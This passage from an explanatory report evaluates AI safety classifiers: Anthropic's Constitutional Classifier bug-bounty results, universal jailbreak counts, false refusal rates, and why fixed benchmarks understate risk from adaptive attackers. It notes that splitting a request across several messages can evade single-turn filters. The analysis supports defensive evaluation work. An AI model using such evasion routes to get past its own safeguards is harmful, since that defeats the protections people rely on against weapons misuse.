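Cunningham and colleagues tested each design in turn against attacks, using eight CBRN questions and offering rewards of up to $35,000. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give on more than five of the eight questions. This threshold partly answers Willison's objection, because an attack no longer has to work on every question to count.

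| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% compute overhead for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

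The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, while the old design had 13 in 695,000. If the two were equally robust, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the new system about 15% of the time. The counts are too small to distinguish the final system from the two-stage cascade. The three newer systems, which all judge question and answer together, had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts combined. Chance would produce a difference that large from the old design only about 5% of the time, so judging them together probably helps. These calculations assume that attempts are independent and every round is equally hard, although the team changed half of the questions and the rewards between rounds.

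Attackers also found fewer universal jailbreaks, defined here as attacks that got at least half the unrestricted detail on all eight questions. They found four against the old design, one against the exchange classifier, and none against the cascade or the final system. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure to find one against the final system in about 1,700 hours therefore does not prove that none exists.

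Some successful attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack method and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured by this, since the size of the drop varies and a better attack might avoid it.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 points measured in 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the team's rebuilt version of the old design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system. The abstract on the ICLR conference page gives the cascade's figures, a 0.036% refusal rate and a 5.4-fold saving.

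A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, far below the rate of about 4% for general safety filters on benchmarks. Most of the refusals in that 0.05% may still be mistakes, because real attempts to build weapons are so rare.

Cunningham and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.05% figure comes from a "shadow deployment" on that model's traffic in December 2025. The term usually means that the filter scored real conversations without acting on the scores. The exchange classifier and the cascade had protected Claude Opus 4. These accounts predate Anthropic's later models, so they don't show what protects them.

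### What the constitution contributed

Developers can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new data. Sharma and colleagues did this when they moved from CBRN weapons in general to chemical weapons. They report that they could adapt the classifiers quickly when they noticed weaknesses, without collecting data by hand. In preliminary experiments, they reduced false positives by adding harmless categories for topics that an earlier version had wrongly refused, then retraining. They don't report how long an update takes or what it costs.

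Most of the improvement between 2025 and 2026 came from changes other than the specification. The exchange classifier was the old input classifier given more text, and the probe was trained on about a quarter as much data of the same kind as before. However well a specification defines violations, a filter can't detect one if it never receives the part of the conversation that reveals it.

None of the tests compares a classifier trained from the constitution with one trained on a curated dataset for the same domain. The comparisons were with no classifier, a prompted classifier or another design trained on generated data. A filter trained on several thousand questions written by weapons experts might do as well or better. Such a dataset would be dangerous to collect and store, which is a practical reason to generate the data instead, as NVIDIA did for harms that were unsafe for annotators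 to write about. The results show that a specification-trained filter can be robust in a narrow domain, but not that it is more robust than one trained on human-labelled data.

### Everyday rules and determined attackers

Chemical weapons are in some ways easier to write a specification for than the everyday subjects of SGM's rules. An international treaty lists the most dangerous substances, but there is no comparable reference for a term like SGM's "Western cultural values". Legitimate users also rarely need the forbidden content, so a broad harmless list can cover most of what they ask. The difficulty comes from attackers, and Anthropic paid $95,000 through the bug bounty and $55,000 through the demonstration to find them.

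In BARRED, Mazza and Levi measured accuracy on fixed examples for four tasks. Their generator wrote conversations in which users try to manipulate an assistant, but nobody saw the filter's verdict and tried again. Fatehkia and colleagues also appear to have tested SGM and PAM on fixed sets. HarmBench, one of SGM's four public benchmarks, includes jailbreaks, but they target the chat model and don't adapt to the filter that checks its answers.

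A fixed test can make a filter look much safer than it is against someone who keeps trying. If a filter catches a share R of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − Rⁿ

If a filter has 90% recall, which would be good on most of the benchmarks, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting past it within seven attempts. At 99.9% recall, reaching the same odds takes about 700 attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attackers learn from each failure, but an application can also suspend an account after repeated flags.

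SGM's filter has one advantage over the first Constitutional Classifiers because it reads the question together with the answer. But it handles only one turn at a time, so an attacker could spread a request over several messages.

Resistance to attack hardly matters for many everyday rules. A user of a halal cooking assistant gains little by disguising a request for bacon, so the filter mainly needs to catch the assistant's accidental suggestions. But a stalker or a thief would have a reason to keep trying to get around the rule against disclosing employees' GPS locations. BARRED's best filter correctly classified 87% of 112 human-made dialogues for that rule. Before relying on it, a company should have a few people spend some days trying to extract a location while seeing the filter's verdicts.
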